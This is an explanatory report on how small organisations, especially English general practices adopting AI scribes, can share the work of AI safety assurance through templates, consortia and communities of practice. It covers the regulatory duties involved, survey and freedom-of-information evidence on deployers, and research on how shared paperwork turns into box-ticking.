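# Shared safety assurance for small organisations that use AI: templates, consortia and communities of practice

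## What must a small organisation do to use AI safely, and why is that hard to do alone?

In shared safety assurance, several organisations divide the work of showing that an AI system is safe enough to use. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the checks that keep it so. Sharing this work matters most to organisations that buy AI and have no specialists to examine it, such as general practices, small hospitals, town councils, schools and small firms. Each is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system in its own work, while the developer is the organisation that built the system.

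Deployers can share the work in several ways. A template is a prepared document, such as a policy or a risk assessment, that many organisations fill in or adapt. A consortium is a body through which organisations jointly produce standards, documents, tests or services. A community of practice is a looser group of people who do similar work and meet regularly to solve problems and exchange experience. The persistent concern, above all with templates, is box-ticking, where an organisation completes the required documents without changing what it knows, decides or does about a risk.

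An invented but typical example is a general practice in England with nine doctors that wants to buy an AI scribe. The scribe transcribes each consultation and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. The doctor corrects the draft and saves it to the patient's record. To use the scribe safely, the practice must do eight things: choose a product, check the supplier's evidence, assess the hazards on its own premises, test the scribe, train staff, monitor the scribe, report incidents and, if necessary, stop using it.

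### From choosing a scribe to switching it off

The practice first has to decide what it wants the scribe to do, because the scribe's legal status depends on it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not count a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises for a clinician's review, but does count one that suggests diagnoses (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). The maker's advertising can also change the scribe's status. In one of the MHRA's worked examples, a scribe that only summarises becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Reading the supplier's brochures is therefore part of the practice's regulatory work, and someone has to do it again when the supplier adds a feature.

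A small organisation also needs safety evidence from its supplier. NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, tells buyers in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* to ask for the supplier's own safety documents and for error and omission rates from tests with clinicians. It also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks that their entries are complete and does not endorse any of the suppliers.

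Evidence of this kind can be hard to get. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 118 scribes in November 2025, before the registry opened. It found a data-protection statement for 88 of them, but rarely any supporting documents. Nine products claimed to be registered medical devices, and the review found definite matches for six of those on the MHRA's register. Since the MHRA's 2026 guidance, buyers of plain scribes no longer have even that register to consult. The Royal College of Physicians objects, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, that responsibility for a scribe's errors will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

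No supplier can foresee everything that might go wrong in a particular practice, so the practice keeps its own hazard log. This is a list it keeps up to date of what could go wrong, how bad each hazard would be, what the practice does about it and who is responsible. For instance, NHS England warns that an AI scribe may take a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The practice's entry for this hazard would give the harm (a false diagnosis in the record, and perhaps treatment based on it), the control (the doctor reads the draft before the next patient comes in) and the name of the doctor responsible. The entry should also note that this control is weakest when the surgery is running late. The log supports the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. NHS rules require a safety case from each organisation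 that deploys such software.

NHS England expects a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in the relevant standard, to oversee this work. Surrey and Sussex LMCs, local committees that represent family doctors, say it is "unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own". Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited, though the fee is probably a smaller burden than the doctor's time. The committees advise practices to seek help from their integrated care board, the regional NHS body, but say that many boards cannot yet provide it consistently and that the practice remains responsible where they cannot.

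Local validation means testing on the deployer's own data, users and workflow. Each doctor might compare a few dozen drafts with what was said, and count omissions and invented details separately. The practice also needs separate results for patients with some accents and dialects, those who speak English as a second language and those with speech disorders, because NHS England warns that scribes may do worse with these groups. A small organisation has too few cases for this. Even with all patients counted together, if the scribe made a dangerous error in one note out of 200 and each of the nine doctors checked 30 notes, the practice would have about a one-in-four chance of finding no such error among the 270.

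Staff need training in more than how to operate the product. Doctors have to learn where to put the microphone, how to ask a patient's permission, and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it looks finished. They may need training again when a new version is released.

New versions are also a reason to keep monitoring after a good test. NHS England wants deployers to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A doctor at the practice could audit a sample of notes each month and ask whether some patients now avoid appointments because of the microphone. A single score is not enough. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that output of good average quality could still contain consequential errors and need a lot of checking.

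When an error reaches a patient's record, the practice has to correct it, tell the supplier and report it through the NHS's incident system, and also to the MHRA if the product is a medical device. The partners also need to agree beforehand what would make them switch the scribe off, who can make that decision, and how nine doctors would go back to typing the next morning. They need a contract that lets them act, too. In a 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the MHRA ask for contractual rights to audit the supplier, address poor performance and manage changes, including each update of the AI model.

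Practical checklists tend to cover the later steps of this sequence in less detail. A slide in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, lists ten steps for a practice adopting a scribe. Five consist of obtaining or writing documents. None covers how to stop using the scribe, and monitoring is included only to the extent that the safety documents contain a plan for it. A practice could complete the five document steps without anyone comparing a draft note with the consultation it came from.

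### How many organisations manage it

UK family doctors who use AI often obtain the tools themselves. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 study with the Royal College of General Practitioners, surveyed 2,108 family doctors and found that 28% used AI in their clinical work: 13% used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both. More than half of the users therefore had at least one tool that their practice had not provided and may not know about, which makes it hard for the practice to log the hazards. Doctors often choose tools based on colleagues' experience or direct marketing, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025). Some regional boards forbid AI altogether, while others encourage trials.

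In a separate survey from the same year, 95% of the doctors reported no formal training, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025).

American local governments show a similar gap between interest in AI and staffing for it. Writing for the National League of Cities, Jordan (2026) reports in *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI but only 10% have assigned staff to it. Nine per cent of local governments have a formal policy for AI in their internal operations, and 38% of their technology leaders consider their organisations unprepared to use it safely and effectively. These figures come from more than one survey, so the gap is approximate. The evidence on charities and aid bodies is only qualitative. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali,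 Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists and heard that a lack of in-house expertise and dependence on vendors are part of why individual use of AI does not become organisational practice.

The most detailed figures on testing come from US hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey answered by 2,174 hospitals. The survey asked about predictive AI, software that estimates such things as a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital, and what share of these models the hospital had evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias, and through monitoring after launch. Among the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, 46.7% did all three for most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did none of the three that widely, but this group includes hospitals that had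 tested a few of their models.

ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published a brief in September 2025 from the same survey with a much more cheerful headline: 82% of hospitals evaluated their predictive AI for accuracy. That number includes every hospital that had evaluated any model. For all or most models the share was 71%, and for bias the two shares were 74% and 57%. (Everson and colleagues have 65.6% for accuracy on the stricter measure, probably because they counted a wider group of hospitals as users.)

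An older figure also depends on the choice of measure. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* cites a *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data by Nong and colleagues, which found that only 44% of hospitals performed in-house evaluations. That matches ONC's figure for the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023. ONC's figure for accuracy that year was 63%.

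The survey went to chief executives, who were asked to have the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology fill it in. Even so, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. If these answers share a denominator with the 82%, as ONC's notes suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models for accuracy.

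Use has since grown fast. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 73% used it to draft notes from consultations, as the practice's scribe does. Part of the apparent increase comes from a wider survey question, but the share using generative AI built into the electronic record, the older measure, still about doubled, from 31.5% to 61%. Small, remote rural hospitals lagged in predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no significant lag in generative AI after adjusting for other differences. They don't report evaluation rates. The questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), includes a more basic question about the share of a hospital's AI tools for which it has any information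 on development and testing.

For who tests and who does not, the 2024 figures remain the best guide. ONC's breakdown by type of hospital fits its "all or most" totals:

| Evaluated predictive AI, 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system | Under 100 beds | 400 beds or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 41% | 76% | 65% | 74% |
| For bias | 31% | 62% | 52% | 61% |
| Monitoring after launch | 38% | 62% | 53% | 65% |

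Whether hospitals evaluated their AI for accuracy varied more with membership of a hospital system than with size. The share that did so was nine percentage points higher among the largest hospitals than the smallest, but 35 points higher among system hospitals than independent ones. The gap between system and independent hospitals had been 22 points the year before, and it grew because the share rose only among system hospitals. These figures are self-reported and not adjusted for other differences between hospitals, so affiliation may not be the cause. For example, hospitals with the market-leading record system also evaluated far more often than the rest.

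A hospital system can offer its members staff, infrastructure and oversight that an independent hospital has to find for itself. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) suggest this is one reason system hospitals use more AI. They want researchers to evaluate shared technical expertise for hospitals with fewer resources.

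The survey results may already reflect some of that sharing. The survey asked about evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because a central team had tested the model on data from sister hospitals. Part of the lead in the table may therefore come from tests that one team ran and many hospitals reported, whether or not the result held on their own wards.

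## Which parts of the work can be shared, and which must be done on site?

When a central team tests a model on one hospital's data, the other hospitals in the group learn something about the product but less about their own wards. England's health service has two software safety standards that separate these kinds of knowledge, so they are a useful guide for working out what small organisations can share.

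The Data Coordination Board published DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for deployers, which range from large hospitals to general practices. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must assess the risks in its product's design, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep its safety documents up to date as the product changes. Under DCB0160, a deployer must assess what could go wrong when it introduces, uses, updates and removes the product. According to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, a product needs only one DCB0129 safety case, which every buyer can reuse, but each organisation that uses the product needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

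The deployer starts from the manufacturer's findings. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that any health organisation considering a product can ask for these findings and should receive them. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to document them well enough for the deployer to make an informed risk assessment.

An AI scribe's manufacturer might list invented symptoms as a hazard and clinician review as the control. The manufacturer can put a warning on the screen and measure how often testers overlook an invented symptom, but only the practice can give its doctors time to read the notes. The product safety case therefore depends on assumptions about the product's users, and a good local assessment checks whether those assumptions hold.

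The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, well before AI scribes. Health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason. Parliament has since changed the duty for such standards to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the older duty still governs the current versions, and only future versions are likely to use the new powers. No central body monitors whether organisations meet the standards.

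Data protection follows a similar pattern under a separate law. The UK GDPR requires the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data to assess any high-risk use before it begins. For patient records, that organisation is normally the practice, even if the recordings go to the supplier's servers. The law allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations, so practices can share the description of where recordings go and how long the supplier keeps them. Each practice must still add which of its staff can see the drafts, what it tells patients and what happens when a patient refuses. It also needs the clinical assessment, because a scribe that handles recordings lawfully can still write down the wrong dose.

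### Sorting the hazards of an AI scribe

Some of the scribe's hazards come almost entirely from the product, and others almost entirely from the practice. The table sorts six examples and is not an official list.

| Hazard | Type | What one shared assessment can establish | What each practice has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or omitted content | Common | How often it happens, in a large set of test consultations | Whether its own drafts look much worse than that |
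| Errors with some accents | Local | Error rates for the accents in the test | Which accents its patients have, and how the scribe copes in its rooms |
| Faulty link to the record system | Local | Whether the link works in a standard installation | Whether drafts reach the right patient's record with its own settings |
| Nobody checks the note properly | Local | Which errors reviewers tend to miss | Who checks, when, and what happens on a busy day |
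| Misheard drug or dose | Mixed | How often the scribe mishears drug names | Whether a letter or prescription can go out before the doctor checks |
| New version of the model | Mixed | What changed, and the new error rates | Whether its settings and working habits still suit the product |

The best work to share is on hazards that many organisations face. A single practice sees too few consultations to measure how often an AI scribe records a symptom that nobody mentioned, and if a hundred practices each tried, they would mostly repeat one another's work. One large test, or pooled results from many practices, can give a much better estimate.

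The harm from a shared hazard still varies from site to site. The risk to patients is roughly the rate of dangerous errors in the drafts multiplied by the share of those errors that doctors miss. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error at every practice. If the doctors at one practice miss one in ten of these errors, one saved note in 2,000 will be dangerous. If the doctors at another are rushed and miss four in ten, the figure is one in 500. Patients at the second practice face four times the risk, even though both practices have the same product and supplier documents.

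Errors with accents come partly from the product, so a supplier can measure its error rate for a given accent once and publish it for everyone. An overall average is of little use to a practice with an unusual mix of patients. Suppose an AI scribe makes errors in 1% of notes for most speakers and 5% for one group. The overall rate is 1.2% at a practice where that group makes up a twentieth of the patients, and 3.4% where it makes up 60%. A practice can easily work out its own rate, but only if the supplier publishes results for each group. The published figures still don't account for local conditions, such as an echo in the consulting room or a patient whose daughter interprets.

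Links to record systems vary by system, so every practice that uses the same one may have the same fault. Oskrochi and colleagues give the example of QRISK2, a calculator that family doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. In the version built into the record system supplied by TPP, errors in matching medical codes put patients in the wrong risk groups. The fault lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Testing the calculator by itself would have missed the fault, and a single practice would have had trouble noticing it. Practices with the same record system therefore have good reason to test together for such faults.

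The best-known evidence that context matters comes from predictive AI. Epic, the American maker of hospital record systems, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites an external validation that gave the model an AUROC of 0.63, far below what Epic had advertised. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A score of 0.63 means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model assigns the higher risk to the right patient 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

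Bielick and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to differences between the patients a developer tests on and those a hospital treats, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Two teams can also get different scores because they define sepsis differently, or because only one of them counts warnings that arrive after the doctor has already noticed it. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the advertised figure would have expected the model to perform much better than it did in the validation.

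Epic has since revised the model, so the old score is no guide to how it performs today. Local testing for accuracy also became more common among US hospitals between 2023 and 2024, according to the ONC figures. The lesson applies only partly to scribes, because a doctor can compare a draft note with a conversation that has just ended, whereas nobody can check a sepsis warning until the patient's condition becomes clear.

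Local results also go out of date. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four machine-learning models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years. Performance declined gradually as the patients changed, most noticeably at one year. A practice that tests its AI scribe only at launch can expect the result to become less reliable, even if the supplier never changes the product.

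### What sharing does to the cost

A simple formula shows how far sharing can reduce the cost of assurance. Let F be the cost of the work that organisations can share, N the number of sites that share it and L the cost of the local work at each site. Each site then pays

F/N + L

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shareable work costs £60,000 and the local work £4,000. A practice on its own would pay £64,000, which no practice would do for a scribe. If 100 practices share the common work, each pays £600 for it and £4,000 for its own local work, a total of £4,600, or 93% less.

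Local work was about 6% of the cost for the practice on its own and is 87% of the cost for a practice in the group. Skipping it would have saved the practice on its own very little, but it saves a practice in the group most of its cost and still leaves £60,000 worth of well-written documents to show an inspector. A hurried practice manager will therefore look first at the local work for savings.

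Recruiting more members saves little after a certain point. Doubling the group from 100 to 200 practices saves each of them another £300, while making the local work 10% cheaper saves each £400. With a thousand practices the cost is £4,060 each, and recruitment alone can never bring it below the £4,000 that each practice spends on local work. An established group would therefore do better to make local checks quicker, for example with a ready-made set of test consultations that a doctor can read aloud in an afternoon, than to improve its shared documents.

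The formula leaves out some work. Someone has to run the group, and a new version of the product may mean redoing much of the shared work. The boundary between F and L can also move. For instance, if a supplier publishes its error rates by accent, each practice can calculate some of what it previously had to measure.

### What NHS organisations have on file

Oskrochi and colleagues provide the best evidence of what deployers do under such a system. In February and March 2025 they sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England (hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts and the regional integrated care boards). They asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used and how many had the safety reports that the two standards call for. By June, 204 had replied, and the 178 that gave a number reported 14,747 deployments in total. A product in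 use at 50 trusts counts as 50 deployments, which is appropriate because each trust needs its own local assessment.

Not every organisation could answer every question, so the percentages rest on slightly different totals and add up to a little more than 100:

| Safety reports on file | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both product and local | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Product only (DCB0129) | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
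| Local only (DCB0160) | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

If the same share held for all 14,747, more than 10,000 deployments would have no documented assurance at all.

By the cost argument, organisations should keep the cheap shared document, which is the manufacturer's product safety case, and skip the expensive local one. That happened in 8.7% of deployments, but far more often both were missing. The manufacturer is supposed to have written the product safety case already, and the buyer only has to ask for it, so making a document free to reuse evidently does not ensure that organisations collect it. One organisation replied that its procurement process did not request the document, that suppliers should provide it by default, and that nobody recorded whether they had.

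The two reports also tend to occur together. Organisations had a local assessment roughly two-thirds of the time when they held the product report, compared with about 6% of the time when they did not. These figures are approximate because the totals differ. This may be because the manufacturer's hazard list makes the local work easier, but it is at least as likely that organisations with a competent safety officer obtain both reports and those without one obtain neither.

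Results varied widely between organisations. In the median organisation, 25.6% of deployments had both reports, compared with 17.3% of all deployments pooled together, so organisations with many systems generally did worse. Thirteen organisations reported having both for every system they used. Eight of these were integrated care boards, which typically run only a handful of systems, but one was a trust with 50. Sixteen organisations had no system with both reports.

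These figures measure paperwork and could mislead in either direction. The organisations reported on themselves, often from incomplete records, and differed in what they counted. One counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records), while others listed more than a thousand technologies. A missing report does not prove that a system is dangerous, and the study had no data on how complex or widely used each system was. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems with years of trouble-free operation probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and point to a fault in the national breast-screening system that went undiscovered for nine years and affected 122,000 women.

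A report on file also does not prove that anyone did the work. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases. They warn that some organisations only minimally adapt a template, some do not update their safety case after the system changes, and some adopt a complete one from elsewhere without tailoring it. The 17.3% with both reports includes an unknown number of such cases, and the counts come from the organisations' own replies. Two of the study's four researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that the NHS needs more of these services.

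The study did not cover general practices or social care, so nobody knows how many practices have a local assessment for their scribe. There is little reason to expect organisations with fewer specialists to do better. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, write that a letter from NHS England about scribes revealed that many clinicians did not know their legal obligations for digital tools.

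A follow-up by Roy-Highley and colleagues, published in *BMJ Innovations* in August 2026, looked for the causes. It used the free-text replies to the same requests and unpublished figures on how much time clinical safety officers had for the work. According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, the average organisation had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time officers, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. The average trust in the 2025 study reported 107 deployments, which is about 80 for each full-time officer, or less than three working days a year for each deployment.

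Even that is probably an overestimate. Most officers did the job alongside other duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time went into it, according to a press release from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. Eleven had made it part of a senior post such as chief nurse, so the work fell to the people with the least time for it. Roy-Highley and colleagues found four causes that made one another worse: staff did not understand the standards, oversight was immature, the assurance process did not work well, and organisations treated the safety officer's role as an extra task for someone with another job. Shared documents could help with the first and third, but they do not give anyone more time.

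### Should a central body do the assessing?

If thousands of organisations cannot do this work, a national body could do more of it for them. In *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body reports that assessing the risks of electronic prescribing systems is complex and takes a lot of resources, and that not all hospital trusts have the capacity, capability or support to do it robustly. A practice with nine doctors is unlikely to manage it if some trusts cannot. The investigators recommend a national framework for the core safety of these systems and national mechanisms to assure it.

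Some product checks are already done centrally. Under the supplier requirements mentioned earlier, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group reviews a manufacturer's hazard log and safety case before issuing a "Clinical Authority to Release". Buyers then know that specialists have examined the manufacturer's evidence, an assurance they don't get from the self-certified registry of scribe suppliers.

Such a check does not relieve the deployer of responsibility. The same group endorsed the safety approach behind a technical guide for linking decision-support software, but NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* states that the endorsement transferred no risk to the group. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation still had to manage clinical risk. A practice that relied on national approval alone would still be answerable for a danger in its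 own workflow that the national assessors had never seen.

A central assessor's mistakes also reach everyone. The QRISK2 fault affected so many people because so many practices relied on the same software, and a faulty national assessment could spread just as widely. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI, set up to advise on AI in British healthcare, concluded in September 2026 that current approaches suit products that are easier to assess at a single point in time. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's view that AI products may change rapidly and perform differently in different settings. A central approval could therefore be out of date within months, and might never have suited a particular practice.

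These objections count against a central assessment that replaces the local one, but they are much weaker against one that replaces a hundred separate readings of the same supplier's documents. Roy-Highley and colleagues propose combining centralised assessment of products with local management of risk. They also want a way to identify standard deployment hazards, so that a safety officer would not have to start from scratch.

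In the 2025 study, Oskrochi and colleagues had already asked for a central and preferably public database of product safety reports. Since about three-quarters of deployments had no product report on file, this would probably be one of the cheapest improvements. They also want trusts to be able to share their local assessments and alert one another quickly to incidents. This is compatible with their warning about copied safety cases, because a practice can read another's hazard log to find dangers it had overlooked, provided it then checks whether the other practice's controls would work on its own premises.

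Bielick and colleagues raise the possibility that a hospital without the resources to evaluate an AI system safely should perhaps not use it. They also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation and public bodies to pay for the supporting infrastructure. A strict rule against using AI systems without the resources to evaluate them would keep AI scribes out of most small practices today. It would also put commercial pressure on vendors to make local testing cheap, which they have little reason to do while practices buy scribes without testing them.

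NHS England is now reviewing both standards. All 11 focus groups it held between January and July 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and participants widely supported lighter requirements for lower-risk products. NHS England ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and plans to publish a report on the responses, with its proposed approach to revising the standards. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, supports the standards but argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026) that organisations have reduced them to a documentation exercise to satisfy procurement. Flashman wants safety officers to have more time, authority and protection, and does not want a new standard.

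NHS England's consultation asked how to support small organisations with limited resources, how to apply the standards where many organisations use similar technology, and whether templates, peer mentoring or product certification would help. But it put these questions in an optional part about guidance and support, and told respondents that changes to the standards would probably come from a different part. Small practices may therefore get better templates before the work is divided differently.

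The government has accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). One is for contracts that set out which risk controls the manufacturer will provide and which the healthcare provider will. Another is for an "AI readiness toolbox", to which providers would contribute their own risk controls in return for access to a repository of other providers' practice.

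## How does shared paperwork lose its content, and how can that be detected?

The repository that the National Commission recommends would also give a practice manager finished paragraphs to paste into a form. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations keep documents that have little to do with their work, and most of the explanations don't depend on dishonesty.

### Why organisations keep documents they do not use

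Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and procedures because society expects them to. An organisation with the expected structure gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure improves its work. This matters most where outsiders can't easily judge results. Customers can inspect a car, but few people can tell how well a school has taught, so schools depend more on certificates. Safety is at least as hard to judge as teaching, because a medical practice that has had no accident with its AI scribe may have been careful or lucky.

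The rules organisations are expected to adopt are general, but work varies from place to place. Enforcing every rule would disrupt the work, and close inspection would expose how often people depart from the rules. Organisations cope by letting practice differ from formal policy, or results differ from what the practice was meant to achieve, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan add that accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this and accept credentials at face value.

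An organisation whose paperwork is decoupled from its work may still do that work well. Meyer and Rowan expected staff to keep things running informally, and took no position on whether such organisations were less effective overall. A practice could have a copied hazard log and nine doctors who read every note carefully. Paperwork that lacks real content is therefore a reason to check the work itself, but does not by itself prove that patients are in danger.

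*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff do not do what the policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, they do it, but it contributes little to the policy's purpose. For example, a medical practice's hazard log might require a monthly audit of notes. If nobody carries out the audit, that is policy–practice decoupling. It is means–ends decoupling if an administrator checks 20 notes a month for spelling and missing headings but never compares one with the consultation. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more prevalent and consequential form today, and say that it diverts resources from an organisation's core goals. It is also harder to detect, because an inspector who asks whether the practice follows its own policy will find that it does.

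Michael Power, a professor at the London School of Economics, traced box-ticking to the demand that organisations be able to show their risk management to an auditor. According to a summary of this research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, easily auditable risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones. In an AI scribe's hazard log, for example, the supplier's signed and dated data-protection certificate is easier to audit than a doctor's habit of skimming drafts after six o'clock, although the skimming is probably the greater danger. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises a similar worry about risk registers, which help staff manage risks but also serve as evidence when someone has to account for them. Staff may come to write the registers as evidence at the expense of managing the risks.

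Some documents describe controls that could never work. Clarke's *Mission Improbable*, a 1999 study of plans for oil spills, nuclear attack and reactor meltdowns, calls these "fantasy documents", which had no chance of succeeding but reassured the public and the organisations themselves. According to *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the Alaskan oil industry planned for recovering 62.5% of a 4,000-barrel spill, with skimmers collecting 1,000 barrels at sea and crews recovering 1,500 from the shore. Clarke would consider 20% a success, and writes that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered that much.

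The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to a huge spill with little change. Officials approved the plans without demanding realistic tests. A template can similarly carry evidence about an AI scribe into a setting it doesn't fit. An error rate from clear recordings of two speakers may be correct but still be copied into the safety case of a clinic where half the consultations go through an interpreter.

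Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish between two things. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to demonstrate, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that organisations still need safety work, because without it they could not convince outsiders that they were doing enough, and so could not carry on their business.

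In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) said that people do safety work to demonstrate safety to others, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. They accepted that some of this work makes a large difference, but said it is very hard to point to a particular risk assessment and show what it changed.

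### When a formality grows into practice

A document adopted for show can still change what an organisation does later. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits around San Francisco, about half of them with annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing one, and 80 of their directors discussed it in enough detail to analyse. Of these 80, 71 had planned at least partly to meet an immediate need, often a funder's demand.

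Planning altered ordinary routines in 49 organisations (61%), while in 24 (30%) the plan changed nothing in daily work. Only nine directors did not cite an immediate need as a reason for planning, so at least 40 of those 49 organisations had started at least partly because of one. A document produced under outside pressure can evidently still change how an organisation works.

The result is encouraging but tentative. The directors were describing their own organisations, and two researchers who classified the same interviews agreed only 74% of the time on how an organisation used its plan. The researchers also excluded 13 directors who knew too little about their plan or would not discuss it. If all 13 plans were hollow, the hollow share would be 40%. The researchers did not assume that the organisations with new routines were doing more good. They call that group's behaviour "symbolic implementation"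 because the link between planning and an organisation's purpose often remained unclear.

The interviews also show why some plans failed. One director did planning because "it's what other people want". The head of an infertility support group, by contrast, was sincere about the plan but then found that the group could not afford the staff. Larger companies show the same mixture. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals, concluded that firms under identical pressure decouple policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unintentionally. In a small practice, stricter inspection may prompt a partner who does not care to act, but a practice with no time will probably respond by making the form look better.

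Another, simpler argument for templates is that many organisations would otherwise do nothing, as the missing NHS safety reports suggest. A practice manager who has never thought about invented symptoms will learn of them from even a crude checklist, and may mention them at the next staff meeting. Checklists are good at passing on known hazards that are new to the reader, but they help much less with a hazard that exists only in one building.

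### How a template empties

Suppose a consortium of medical practices hires a safety engineer to write a template hazard log for an AI scribe. One row lists a wrong drug dose as the hazard, "clinician reviews the note" as the control and "low" as the remaining risk.

**Prefilled answers discourage people from looking for risks.** A practice manager given an empty row has to ask what could go wrong with doses at this practice. If the row is already full, the manager only has to check for anything obviously false, and nothing is. Changing "low" to "medium" requires a reason and probably an awkward conversation with the partners, so it is easier to leave it alone. The engineer's text also makes an unexamined risk look like an examined one, whereas an empty box would show that nobody knows the answer.

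**The author and the user are different people.** The engineer has never worked at the practice, and the doctors who are supposed to apply the control may never open the log. In HindSight (2017), a magazine on aviation safety, the intensive-care doctor Carl Horsley counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in one healthcare organisation. Nearly 19%, or about 400, had been opened fewer than five times, including by their authors. Horsley thought that staff often wrote them to satisfy external agencies. Authors can go years without finding this out, because people who depart from a procedure have little reason to tell them. Field workers at one company told Provan that they reported only "things that we can't hide".

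**Inspectors grade the document.** Provan and Rae have some sympathy with inspectors, because whether people are working safely can change within a day, often out of sight, while the file is always available. But an organisation that expects inspectors to grade its file will improve the file, usually by adding to it, since inspectors are more likely to criticise a missing hazard than an irrelevant one. Provan came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

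The habit can have serious results. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed what investigators in 44 major accident reports thought safety audits should have done. The failures included audits that concentrated more on paperwork than on operations, and audits that missed threats while praising the organisation's performance. Since every case ended in an accident, the study can show some of the ways audits fail but not how often they do.

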